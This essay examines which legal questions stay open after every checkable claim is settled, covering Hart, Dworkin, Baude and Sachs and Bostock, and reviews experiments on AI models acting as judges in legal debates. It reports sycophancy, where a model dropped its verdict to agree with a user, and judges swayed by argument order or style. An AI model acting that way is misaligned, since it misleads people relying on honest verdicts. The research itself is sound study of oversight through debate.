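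Perfect quotation checks would give a judge in this debate the exact words of the statute, the dictionaries and the earlier decisions. If the debaters challenged each other well, the judge could also dismiss some bad arguments, such as the claim that sex must be the main reason for a firing. But the judge could easily mistake a long list of verified citations for a strong case. The dozens of statutes and orders Kavanaugh cites are good evidence that people distinguish sex from sexual orientation, but Gorsuch accepts that distinction, and the citations are much weaker evidence about the step where the two disagree.

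### A case the checks can decide

*Phillips* resembles *Bostock* because the employer again acted on sex together with another trait. The company refused to hire women with young children but allegedly hired men with children of the same age. It argued that it objected to mothers of young children, not to women, and that it hired more women than men overall.

The debaters would first check the company's hiring records. If these confirm the policy, the judge can imagine a rejected applicant as a man with the same young children, whom the company would hire. The judge can't hold motherhood constant, because no man is a mother. Alito makes this point himself, and says that a rule separating mothers from other parents draws a distinction based on sex. The company's overall preference for women doesn't help its case, because Alito and Gorsuch agree that the statute protects individuals.

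The other open steps don't rescue the company. A narrower reading of the phrase as requiring equal treatment of men and women still covers this policy. So does Alito's account of how readers in 1964 understood the law. If later silence counts as approval, it favours the applicant, because Congress has left the decision in place since 1971. The company could win if the law reached only the specific practices people had foreseen, and an appeals court did rule for it in 1969. But neither dissent in *Bostock* defends so strict a limit. On every approach in the three opinions, the policy is sex discrimination once the hiring records confirm the facts. (A separate exception covers jobs that genuinely require one sex, and the company could still try to prove that with evidence about the work.)

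One case can contain both kinds of question. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld state laws that keep transgender girls and women off female school sports teams. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Upholds State Restrictions on Transgender Athlete Participation* (2026) reports that the justices were unanimous about Title IX, the statute on sex discrimination in education. The parties agreed that "sex" in Title IX meant biological sex, and the regulations expressly allow separate teams where selection depends on competitive skill. The Court distinguished *Bostock* because Title VII, the statute in that case, has no such provision for the workplace. The challengers also relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which contains no rule about sports teams. The justices were not unanimous on that claim.

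## What is left when every checkable claim is settled?

In *Bostock*, one step stayed open because it lacked evidence, and another because the justices disagreed about whether the evidence mattered. At least five kinds of question can remain after debaters have settled every checkable claim.

| What stays open | Example | What debaters can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Which interpretive method to use | May the purpose of the park rule narrow its wording? | What the rule and its preamble contain |
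| How much weight conflicting evidence deserves | The preamble mentions safety, but the council's minutes mostly concern damaged grass | Whether both passages are genuine and complete |
| How general a principle to draw | Does a ruling that allowed an old tram in a park cover trams, machines without motors or all monuments? | Which of these principles fit the court's other rulings |
| Where a vague word stops applying | Is a child's bicycle a "vehicle"? | How people usually use the word |
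| What a moral term requires | Is it "cruel" to keep a prisoner in solitary confinement for decades? | How long the confinement lasted and what it did to the prisoner |

A judge's choice of interpretive method often determines which of the other questions matter. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments". If "cruel" covers only what people considered cruel in 1791, when the states ratified the amendment, then a debate about solitary confinement is largely about history, much of which debaters can check. If the word sets a moral standard that each generation must apply for itself, the historical evidence shows only what earlier people believed. Judges face the same choice with the word "equal" in the Fourteenth Amendment.

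### Vague words and the memorial truck

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the rule against vehicles in the park in 1958 to show that a clear rule can be unclear in some cases. He called this feature of language open texture. A general word has standard cases that everyone recognises, but whoever writes a rule can't foresee every combination of facts or decide in advance what should happen in each. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a motorised wheelchair is harder to classify, and studying the word more closely may not help.

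The truck came from Lon Fuller, an American law professor who answered Hart the same year. Fuller imagined a truck in perfect working order, which would normally be a standard case of a vehicle, and asked whether the rule kept it out if local people wanted it as a memorial. He thought nobody could tell what the rule covered without considering its purpose. People who disagree about the truck may also disagree about why the case is difficult. Some may find it unclear whether "vehicle" covers a truck on a pedestal, while others may think the truck is plainly a vehicle and disagree about whether the rule's purpose can override its plain wording.

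Legislators sometimes deliberately choose a vague word. In *The Law of Interpretation*, Baude and Sachs (2017) give the example of a statute that forbids "neglect" of a child. No list could cover every way of neglecting a child, so the legislature leaves part of the decision to the courts.

Unclear language doesn't always cause a dispute. Baude and Sachs adapt an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they feared violence". Grammatically, "they" could be the committee or the group, but every reader takes it to be the committee. If "advocated" replaces "feared", every reader takes it to be the group. A program that matches quotations couldn't determine who "they" are, but lawyers on opposite sides would give the same answer. Because people's judgements often agree, fewer questions are left in dispute after the checkable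 claims are settled than need judgement.

### Canons that come in pairs

Lawyers read unclear statutes using traditional rules called canons of interpretation. In 1950 the American law professor Karl Llewellyn argued that canons can't decide a hard case by themselves, because courts also accept an opposing canon for almost every one. He printed 28 pairs in two columns, headed "thrust" and "parry". For example, one canon requires courts to give effect to plain language, but its partner lets them depart from that language if the literal result would be absurd or would defeat the statute's purpose. Another requires courts to give every word some effect, while its partner lets them ignore a word that the drafters included by mistake.

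In the park dispute, one debater could quote a court applying the plain-language canon, and the other could quote a court applying the opposing canon. Both quotations might be accurate, in context, and from decisions that are still good law. The judge would then know that courts use both canons, but not which one should prevail here.

Researchers who build software to model legal argument face the same problem. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) gives the example of a park guard who stops a boy, Tom, with a small bicycle because the park bans vehicles. The guard argues that people ordinarily call a bicycle a vehicle. Tom's side argues that letting children cycle there serves the purpose of the rule. The software treats each canon of interpretation as a defeasible rule, one that holds unless a good enough reason defeats it. An argument fails if a surviving argument attacks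 it and is at least as strong.

Tom wins in this example because Janeček and Sartor treat the argument from purpose as stronger. If they reversed the ranking, the guard would win on the same facts. The software can also include arguments about the ranking itself, such as the argument that purpose usually prevails over ordinary language, but someone has to supply those arguments and decide how strong they are.

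### Dworkin's two kinds of disagreement

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished empirical from theoretical disagreement about law. Two people disagree empirically when they accept the same test for valid law but dispute whether something meets it. For example, they might agree that a bill needs a majority vote but disagree about whether it got one. They disagree theoretically when they dispute the test itself.

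One of Dworkin's main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing a will that favoured Elmer. The will met every requirement of the statute, which made no exception for murderers. The majority denied Elmer the inheritance, partly because they believed the legislators would never have wanted a murderer to benefit. The dissent thought that the statute's clear words decided the case. Nobody disputed the murder, the will or the wording, so Dworkin concluded that the judges disagreed about what makes something the law.

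He used such cases against legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what officials do, and need not depend on what is morally right. In Hart's version, each legal system has a rule of recognition, a practice shared by officials who feel bound to use certain tests for valid law. American judges, for example, refuse to apply statutes that conflict with the Constitution and regard this as a duty. If shared practice fixes the tests, people who disagree about a test should be able to settle it by finding out what most judges do, but the judges in *Riggs* weren't arguing about that.

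### Leiter's reply

Leiter (2009), in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement*, accepts that positivists can't take such arguments at face value, and denies that they need to. Where officials share no practice, he argues, there is no fact about which test is correct. A judge who claims that there is one may be honestly mistaken. Otherwise the judge is insincere, and is arguing for what the law should be while presenting it as what the law is. (Leiter allows that judges may do this without being fully aware of it.)

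He also argues that these cases are rare. He pictures legal questions as a pyramid, with the disputes in the highest court at the top and the problems people bring to lawyers at the bottom. Most problems go no further than the lawyer's office, because the lawyer can tell the client what the law is. Of 236,256 cases in the federal trial courts in 2007, 9,858, or about 4 percent, ended at trial.

Those figures are weak evidence of agreement, because people also settle to save money or avoid risk, and an unclear law can be a good reason to avoid a trial. Leiter's broader point is still hard to deny, since lawyers could hardly advise anyone if they constantly disagreed about the tests for valid law. A follower of Dworkin could reply that the disagreement is hidden because judges with different methods usually reach the same result. Leiter answers that judges often switch methods to suit the case,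 so there is little reason to think they silently apply one theory whenever they agree.

If he is right, checkable claims may be enough to settle most everyday legal questions. But people who organise a debate about a contested constitution have chosen one of the rare, harder questions, so their judge may need more than checkable claims to decide it.

The evidence that the judges in *Riggs* were insincere is mixed. Robert Earl, who wrote the majority opinion, had dissented a year earlier when the court let a convict keep his property. Leiter suggests that Earl used the legislature's supposed intention to recover some of what he had lost. The dissenter, John Gray, wrote in another case decided on the same day that courts should interpret statutes according to their intent, which Leiter thinks contradicts Gray's literal reading in *Riggs*. But Gray went on to say that courts should normally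 find that intent in the plain words, and look elsewhere only if the result is absurd or the meaning obscure. He could consistently have held that view in both cases. Even if Earl wanted to punish Elmer, that wouldn't show that his legal argument was wrong or that the question had no right answer.

Leiter is more convincing about *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), another of Dworkin's main examples. The Supreme Court stopped work on a dam that had already cost $78 million because the dam threatened a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. Dworkin thought the majority applied the statute's clear words even though the result seemed silly, while the dissent used a different test that required common sense. Leiter points out that both sides thought Congress's intention controlled. The dissent accepted that the Court would have to enforce even an absurd result if Congress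 had clearly intended it. On this reading, the two sides had an empirical disagreement about the evidence of what Congress wanted.

An empirical disagreement in Dworkin's sense can remain after every checkable claim is settled. Both sides in *Hill* had the same statute and the same records of how Congress had written it, but they disagreed about how much that evidence proved, and more quotations were unlikely to settle the disagreement. The legislature's intention in *Riggs* also depends on how generally one describes it. It is hard to believe that legislators intended to let a murderer profit from his crime, but easy to believe, as Leiter notes, that they intended courts to enforce wills as written.

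The legal philosopher Leslie Green goes further than Leiter, writing in *Are there any ‘theoretical disagreements’ about law?* (2016) that Dworkin "made up not only the term but the thing". That seems too strong. Even Leiter concedes that the judges in *Riggs* appear to have held conflicting beliefs about how to read statutes. The justices in *Bostock* all looked for ordinary meaning, but they openly disagreed about what counts as part of it.

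### From what a text means to what it does

Some constitutional scholars try to identify what is left by dividing a judge's work in two. Lawrence Solum defines interpretation as finding out what a text communicates, and construction as determining its legal effect. If a provision is vague or ambiguous, interpretation may end without an answer. Solum calls the area beyond that point a "construction zone", where officials must decide partly on other grounds. Keith Whittington similarly writes that construction begins where interpretation stops, and he has described construction as a political activity.

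In the park dispute, interpretation might show that people in 1950 called trucks "vehicles" but had no settled usage for a truck on a pedestal. Construction would then determine whether the rule bans the memorial. Quotations, dictionaries and corpus searches help mainly with interpretation.

The distinction between interpretation and construction only roughly separates checkable claims from the rest, because historians and linguists can also disagree about what a text communicated. Scholars also disagree about where construction starts and what it allows. Jack Balkin limits interpretation to points on which people overwhelmingly agree about the original meaning. He allows arguments from precedent, structure and consequences beyond those points. Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner rejected the distinction because they thought it freed judges from the text.

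### Can existing law close the gap?

Baude and Sachs make the best case that less is left than it seems. They agree that language often can't settle a text's legal effect, but they deny that judges must then rely on their own values. They argue that legal systems already have rules of interpretation, and that these rules are themselves law. Most of the rules are unwritten, but like the rest of the law they depend on social facts.

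The first example is a contract for cotton that was to arrive on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, sailing months apart, and each party had a different one in mind, so there was no shared meaning to find. But a court can still ask whether one party had reason to know what the other meant, and hold that against them, as a leading summary of American contract law recommends. The court can then reach a legal answer without determining which ship the contract "really" meant.

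Statutes work similarly. Baude and Sachs imagine a law that punishes "any person who sends live geese through the mails". It doesn't mention accomplices or insanity, but courts would apply the general laws on both without asking whether Congress had thought about them. A debater who quoted "any person" to prove that the law covers the insane would be quoting accurately, but another statute would refute the claim.

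The law has what Baude and Sachs call closure rules, which tell judges what to do when other rules leave them uncertain. Under the rule of lenity, a court resolves doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. Courts read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it. In other cases, a person whose claim depends on a statute usually loses if the statute's meaning stays uncertain.

These rules can produce opposite results for the same truck. Suppose the court can't tell whether the park rule covers memorials. If the council puts up the truck and a resident sues to remove it, the resident must show that the rule bans it and can't, so the truck stays. If the council refuses the truck and a veterans' group sues for permission, the group must show that the rule allows it and can't, so the truck stays out. The two rulings are consistent because neither depends on whether the truck is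 a vehicle.

Baude and Sachs say that law replaces "real answers with fake ones". A speed limit settles how fast people may drive on a road, even though they may never agree on the best speed. Closure rules settle disputes about meaning in the same way.

This also gives Baude and Sachs a reply to Llewellyn. They think courts should treat conflicting canons like conflicting statutes. When two statutes conflict, a court looks for a rule about which one prevails, such as the rule that a later statute overrides an earlier one.

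They also separate canons about language from canons that are rules of law. The canon that every word has some effect is partly a claim about how legislators write, and it loses force if they often repeat themselves for emphasis. In a survey by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, only a small minority of people who draft laws for Congress tried to use terms consistently across statutes on unrelated subjects. A debater could use that result against an argument that "vehicle" must mean the same thing in every law. The rule of lenity doesn't depend on drafters' habits, so a debater who relies on it has to show that it is part of the law, for example by citing the early American judges who applied it. Some disputes about method can therefore become disputes about evidence that a judge can check.

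How much is left in dispute may also vary between countries. Leiter notes that many legal systems have binding rules of interpretation, such as British Columbia's Interpretation Act, and that these rules remove much of the theoretical disagreement found in American cases. Before debating how to read a statute, the debaters should check whether the legislature has already told courts how to read it.

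### When the rules of interpretation are also disputed

The main objection is that people also disagree about the rules of interpretation. Greenberg (2017), in *What Makes a Method of Legal Interpretation Correct?*, argues that Baude and Sachs have only pushed the problem back a step. A judge must know what makes something law to tell whether a method identifies the law correctly, just as a chess player must know what makes a position checkmate to tell whether a given position is one.

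Legal philosophers disagree about whether any of the disputed methods is correct. If Hart is right that shared official practice makes something law, there may be few rules about these methods, because American judges don't share a practice on them. On Dworkin's theory, there may be a correct method even without a shared practice. Greenberg also asks whose customs count, and notes that any set of customs is consistent with many different rules, so the judge would again have to decide how general a principle to draw. Supreme Court decisions offer limited help, because the Court doesn't treat its own statements about method as binding in later cases.

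Greenberg makes this point with an example from Baude and Sachs. When Americans adopted the Constitution, trained lawyers and their popular critics disagreed about how to interpret it. Baude and Sachs say that the lawyers' practice matters more if lawyers have a stronger claim to determine what the law is. Greenberg agrees, but says that a theory of law has to establish whether lawyers have that stronger claim, and that no ordinary legal rule can.

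In *Grounding Originalism*, Baude and Sachs (2019) ask how practice can settle disputes when theories of law give it different roles. They argue that American practice requires a form of originalism, because the legal system's official story is that it follows the law of the Founding and any lawful changes since. But judges who openly weigh consequences or current values might not recognise their practice in this description.

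Closure rules can also fail to settle a case. Two judges may agree about the rule of lenity but disagree about how much doubt triggers it, so one finds a criminal statute clear and never reaches the rule, while the other finds it ambiguous and may acquit. Baude and Sachs accept that no set of rules can remove this kind of uncertainty. The parties may also dispute who bears the burden, as they did in the birthright citizenship case. And if a statute allows "reasonable" fees or lets a court move a case "in the interest of justice", the rules of interpretation can't determine what reason or justice requires.

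### Does choosing a method require a value judgement?

In *There Is Nothing That Interpretation Just Is*, Sunstein (2015) argues that the idea of interpretation doesn't require any particular method. If a friend suggests meeting at "my favorite restaurant", you would ask which one she has in mind. But an official checking a food label that lists cherries cares what shoppers will understand, whatever the manufacturer meant. Neither reader is wrong, because each reads for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* makes the related point that a method's fairness may be irrelevant to finding out what a text means, but highly relevant to finding the best way to resolve a dispute.

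Sunstein accepts that judges must be faithful to a constitution's text. Several methods meet that condition, so he thinks judges should choose the one that makes the constitutional system best. He sees a good argument that American constitutional law would be far worse if phrases such as "equal protection" covered only the applications people originally expected. Some originalists also defend their method by its results. Scalia, for example, claimed that it limits judges' discretion.

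Fallon, in *The Meaning of Legal “Meaning” and Its Implications*, identifies many things that lawyers may have in mind when they talk about what a provision means. He thinks that in hard cases no fact about language determines which one applies, and existing legal standards usually don't either. In his view, judges should then choose the interpretation with the best combination of good results, respect for the rule of law and support for democracy.

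Baude and Sachs reply that every area of law involves disputed values. People disagree about whether possessing drugs should be a crime, but a judge in a drug case looks up what the law already provides instead of first deciding that question. The judge could do the same for methods of interpretation. This is a good answer to Sunstein, because the law could still require a particular method even if language doesn't. It is less effective against Greenberg, because a drug statute is easy to find, while the supposed unwritten rule favouring a particular method is part of the dispute.

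### Could a debate verdict be correct?

These arguments lead to three views on whether the disagreement that remains after the checkable claims are settled has a right answer. Each view affects what it would mean for an AI judge to decide a legal debate correctly.

Dworkin thought that even hard cases generally have right answers. He wanted judges to look for principles that fit the existing law and show it in its best moral light. If he is right, the verdict on the truck is either correct or incorrect, even though no quotation can prove which. Debaters could partly check fit by listing the earlier rulings that a proposed principle explains and those it contradicts. But the judge would still have to weigh fit against moral appeal. An AI judge might be right in nine out of ten such debates even if no one could show that it did better than chance.

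Hart thinks the law has gaps where its rules run out, and that judges must then use discretion to make new law. A verdict can still be wrong if the judge treats a settled case as open, for instance by letting someone drive an ordinary car through the park. But if the rule really is unsettled for memorials, then "the law bans the truck" and "the law allows it" are both false before the ruling. A debate that assigns those two answers leaves neither debater defending the accurate one, that the law doesn't yet settle the matter. The judge's choice could still be wise or foolish, but an experimenter couldn't mark it correct as a finding about existing law. Leiter takes a similar view of disputes about method where officials share no practice.

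On Baude and Sachs's view, a judge can correctly decide who wins without settling what the word means. If the veterans' group sues for permission and the rule is hopelessly unclear, the correct verdict is that the group loses. To reach it, the judge has to recognise that the rule is unclear and know who bears the burden. A debate on the question "Does the rule ban the truck?" leaves out who is suing and what they want, so the judge couldn't apply the closure rule. The debaters would need to argue a real or imagined lawsuit.

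The same verdict could be right under one theory of law and wrong under another. If the best principle behind the town's laws favours memorials, Dworkin's approach could support the veterans' group, even though the group would lose under a closure rule. To mark the verdict, an experimenter would first have to choose between these theories.

If people also disagree about the closure rule, Baude and Sachs fall back on rules of authority, such as the rule that five Supreme Court justices outvote four. The vote determines which order people must obey, but the four can still believe that the five misread the law. An AI judge's verdict would be binding in this way only if a legal system gave it that authority.

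## How do human and AI judges decide what cannot be checked?

Courts have to decide hard cases even though philosophers disagree about whether those cases have right answers. Human judges often disagree about who should win, but the rate varies by court. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, found a dissent in roughly 3 percent of federal appeals court decisions and roughly 60 percent of Supreme Court decisions.

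The two courts hear different cases. An appeals court must decide every appeal, including many from prisoners who have little to lose. The Supreme Court chooses a few dozen cases a year, often because the appeals courts have disagreed about them. Dissent rates also understate disagreement. Writing a dissent takes time and rarely changes the result, so a human judge with doubts may just join the majority.

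Court decisions make disagreement about the law look more common than it is. Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the two sides usually settle when both can predict who would win, so the cases that reach a ruling are disproportionately close ones. Suppose park guards order 1,000 people to remove something under a rule banning vehicles. In 950 cases it is a car, and the owner moves it. The other 50 go to court over bicycles, statues and old trucks, and 20 of those rulings, or 40 percent, include a dissent. Those 20 cases are only 2 percent of all the disputes.

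Politics explains some of the disagreement. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) analysed over 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020. In decisions that set precedent, panels of Democratic judges were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse a Republican trial judge than a Democratic one. Republican panels were 3.6 points less likely to reverse a fellow Republican. The effect has grown, and it also appears in cases with no obvious political content. But these figures can't show which panels read the law correctly, or what the judges were thinking when they reversed.

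### Giving everyone the same case

Experiments can help identify causes by giving everyone the same materials and changing one thing at a time. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about whether statutes were ambiguous. The students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers about whether they themselves found a text ambiguous. This bias disappeared when they were asked whether ordinary readers would all read the text the same way. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2022) reports a similar pattern when people apply a statute to simple cases.

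Closure rules such as lenity apply only when a text is unclear. Blackman (2009), in *New Article*, points out that calling a statute ambiguous lets a human judge do many things that a clear text would rule out. If people find a text unclear partly because they dislike its result, their preferences determine whether the closure rule applies. Asking the judge whether ordinary readers would agree about the text is an easy improvement for an AI debate, since a survey could check the answer. But it changes the question, and a purposivist may not care whether ordinary readers agree.

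Students may also be more biased than the people who decide real cases. Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem was whether leaving water containers in the desert counted as littering. Some participants read that the containers were for migrants, and others that they were for construction workers. The public's answers followed their cultural and political values, and the students' answers did so almost as much. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not, although the judges were as divided as the public about climate change and legalising marijuana.

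Legal experience seems to help people set their politics aside when they read a statute. This finding is compatible with the party differences in real appeals, because the experiment used short problems, while the Supreme Court mostly hears cases that have already divided experienced lawyers.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, adapted from a real one, with briefs on a single simple issue of law. They varied a weak precedent and, separately, legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two versions of the defendant. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

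There were about 16 federal judges for each defendant, so a gap of that size is about seven votes, and the true effect could be much smaller. Later experiments support only part of the result. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions, but no evidence that sympathy did. It is also reasonable for a weak precedent to have a weak effect.

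The written reasons in the 2016 experiment are more troubling because they discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. Anyone who read only these reasons would have concluded that the precedent mattered and the defendant didn't, but the experiment found the reverse.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the same pattern for 91 law students on this case and the opposite pattern for 31 federal judges. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025),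 the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Posner has since described another experiment, on which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no errors. Posner thinks this apparent strength may be a weakness, and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. His argument depends on experienced judges having good reasons when they depart from the rules. That may often be true, but the war crimes experiment doesn't support it, because the facts that influenced the federal judges were chosen because they were irrelevant. Neither experiment shows how an AI judge behaves when the dispute is about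 which rule to follow.

### The same question, twenty times

Researchers have studied this using cases on which human judges split. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 federal appeals that three-judge panels had decided by two votes to one. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. The researchers then asked each of three models every question 20 times, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

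Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 percent. Most of this instability was particular to each model. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, though that is about twice the 11 or 12 expected if the models' instability had been unrelated. The paper compares the models to a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from office after he decided a child custody question by tossing a coin.

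Comparing the models to a coin is a little unfair, because they give reasons for their answers. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had just weighed the arguments or interests differently. One question was whether a limit on advertising was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models answered yes in some runs and no in others.

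The models agreed with the actual rulings 54, 53 and 46 percent of the time, which is close to chance, but with one another 70 to 79 percent of the time. They may have agreed with one another because their training was similar, or because the summaries made one side look stronger than it did in the full record. Purushothama and colleagues add that nothing suggests the cases were chosen for disputes about language, so the figures measure legal judgement in general more than interpretation.

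*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 newer models as judges of other models' answers to general questions. On average, they repeated their verdicts 94 percent of the time on an easier set of questions and 91 percent on a harder one. When the two answers swapped places, seven models were much more likely to change their verdict on the harder set than on the easier one. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder set, so instability on hard questions isn't inevitable.

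### How much does the better advocate matter?

A debate adds another source of error, because one debater may argue better than the other. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this effect without an answer key. It used 15 split decisions, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 arguments in total. In each trial, an AI judge saw the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always by different advocates, and named a winner. The study ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judges, counting some models twice because they ran at two levels of reasoning.

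The advocates appeared at random on either side, so a judge who ignored the arguments would side with each of them about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that half:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates who met in n trials. If one won 75 of 100 trials and the other won 25, the judge's persuadability would be 50/200, or 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when the advocate makes no difference, to 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

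Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Averaged across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the best advocate met the worst, it won 63 to just over 90 percent of the time. With the most persuadable judge, a party who could afford the best model would therefore win about nine out of ten hard cases against a party using the worst.

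A low score can mean that a judge forms its own view of the law, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish these explanations. The first repeated trials with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. In the second, each judge decided a case without any arguments, then decided it afresh after reading an argument for the side it had rejected. The table shows the results for four of the judges.

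| Judge | Best advocate's wins against the worst | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano was the least affected by the quality of the advocates, but its verdicts were guesses, since it changed most of them when the order of the arguments changed and accepted almost any argument presented alone. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much harder to sway with a one-sided argument, which suggests that they made their own judgments. Even so, the order of the arguments decided about one case in six for them, and one in nine for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest judge. These trials paired the most unequal advocates, so evenly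 matched ones might produce more reversals.

In a variant of the one-sided test, the prompt included Claude Sonnet 4.5's own earlier answer, followed by a user's argument for the other side. The model changed its verdict 55 percent of the time instead of 11 percent. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever they are talking to. A debate judge should therefore hear both sides together, and shouldn't announce a provisional verdict that one debater can then argue against.

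### Substance or style?

Better advocates winning is less of a concern if they win by finding better legal arguments. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the real parties' arguments. When a model with the summary argued against the same model without it, the version with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. The margins were small, with win rates from 51 to 68 percent, and only one result was statistically significant by itself. Winning in all eight would be unlikely by chance if the combinations were independent, but they all used the same 15 cases.

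They also expected substance to matter more where the models have more legal knowledge. Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, which fits this expectation, since models are trained on far more American law. With only five cases from each country, though, the American cases may have been more evenly balanced. Substance plays some part, but how much is still unknown.

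Arguments from the wording of a law did better than arguments from its purpose. This could reflect a textualist bias, which would be a serious fault in a judge of constitutional disputes. But advocates may argue from purpose mainly when the wording doesn't support their side, and Suttle and Lillis warn against concluding that such arguments fail because of their type. Some judges also favored the side that made more separate points. The small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, chose that side in 59 percent of trials, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in about 44 percent.

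Human experts offered little help in deciding which arguments deserved to win. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a court. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last.

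The study did not test a full debate, because the advocates never saw or answered each other's arguments and no tool checked their quotations. An opponent who can reply might expose some of the arguments that won on style.

### What judges and debaters already believe

Judges also start with their own opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o served as debater or consultant, with sources to cite, and the judges could question it over three rounds. The study ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

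Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate and went from 61.4 to 60 percent after a consultancy. The difference was largest for judges with mainstream views. A consultancy reduced their accuracy from 63.4 to about 56 percent, and they gave up a correct answer in 22.9 percent of consultancies, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Sceptical judges improved after both procedures, and the difference between the two was too small to rule out chance.

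This is good evidence that an opposing debater protects people from being talked out of the truth, even on a subject where they have strong opinions. The finding should also apply to factual claims in a legal dispute, such as what most people in 1868 thought about the children of visitors. It's much less clear that it applies to disputes about method. A sceptic and a believer in masks both accept that trials are relevant, but a textualist may accept every word of the council's minutes and still deny that they matter.

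AI judges instructed to imitate particular people, including their backgrounds and beliefs, were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent without such instructions. An experimenter could similarly test whether a legal verdict depends on the method of interpretation by giving the same debate to judges instructed to be textualists, originalists and purposivists. But the models would have to represent the methods fairly, and there would be no answer key to check whether they did.

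Carro and colleagues studied questions closer to these disputes, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no known right answer. They put 300 questions to four models, repeating each in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. When the models could choose a side and were told that the judge had a supposed character that conflicted with their earlier answers, they often chose the judge's side. But they were more persuasive when they defended their earlier answers.

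Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the debaters shared the judge's opinions. The judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85 percent of the time, regardless of the debaters or the protocol, which suggests that its own opinions decided most debates. If the debaters shared those opinions, they would win more often when arguing for them, even if belief did not make them argue better. A separate model that compared single arguments also preferred the ones that debaters did not believe, and rated them clearer and more relevant.

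Both explanations are a problem for a debate about a contested constitution. If the debaters are copies of a model that leans towards textualism, the textualist side will have either a better advocate or a more sympathetic judge. Experimenters can at least check for such leanings beforehand by asking the debaters and the judge for their views, wording the question in several ways and presenting no arguments.

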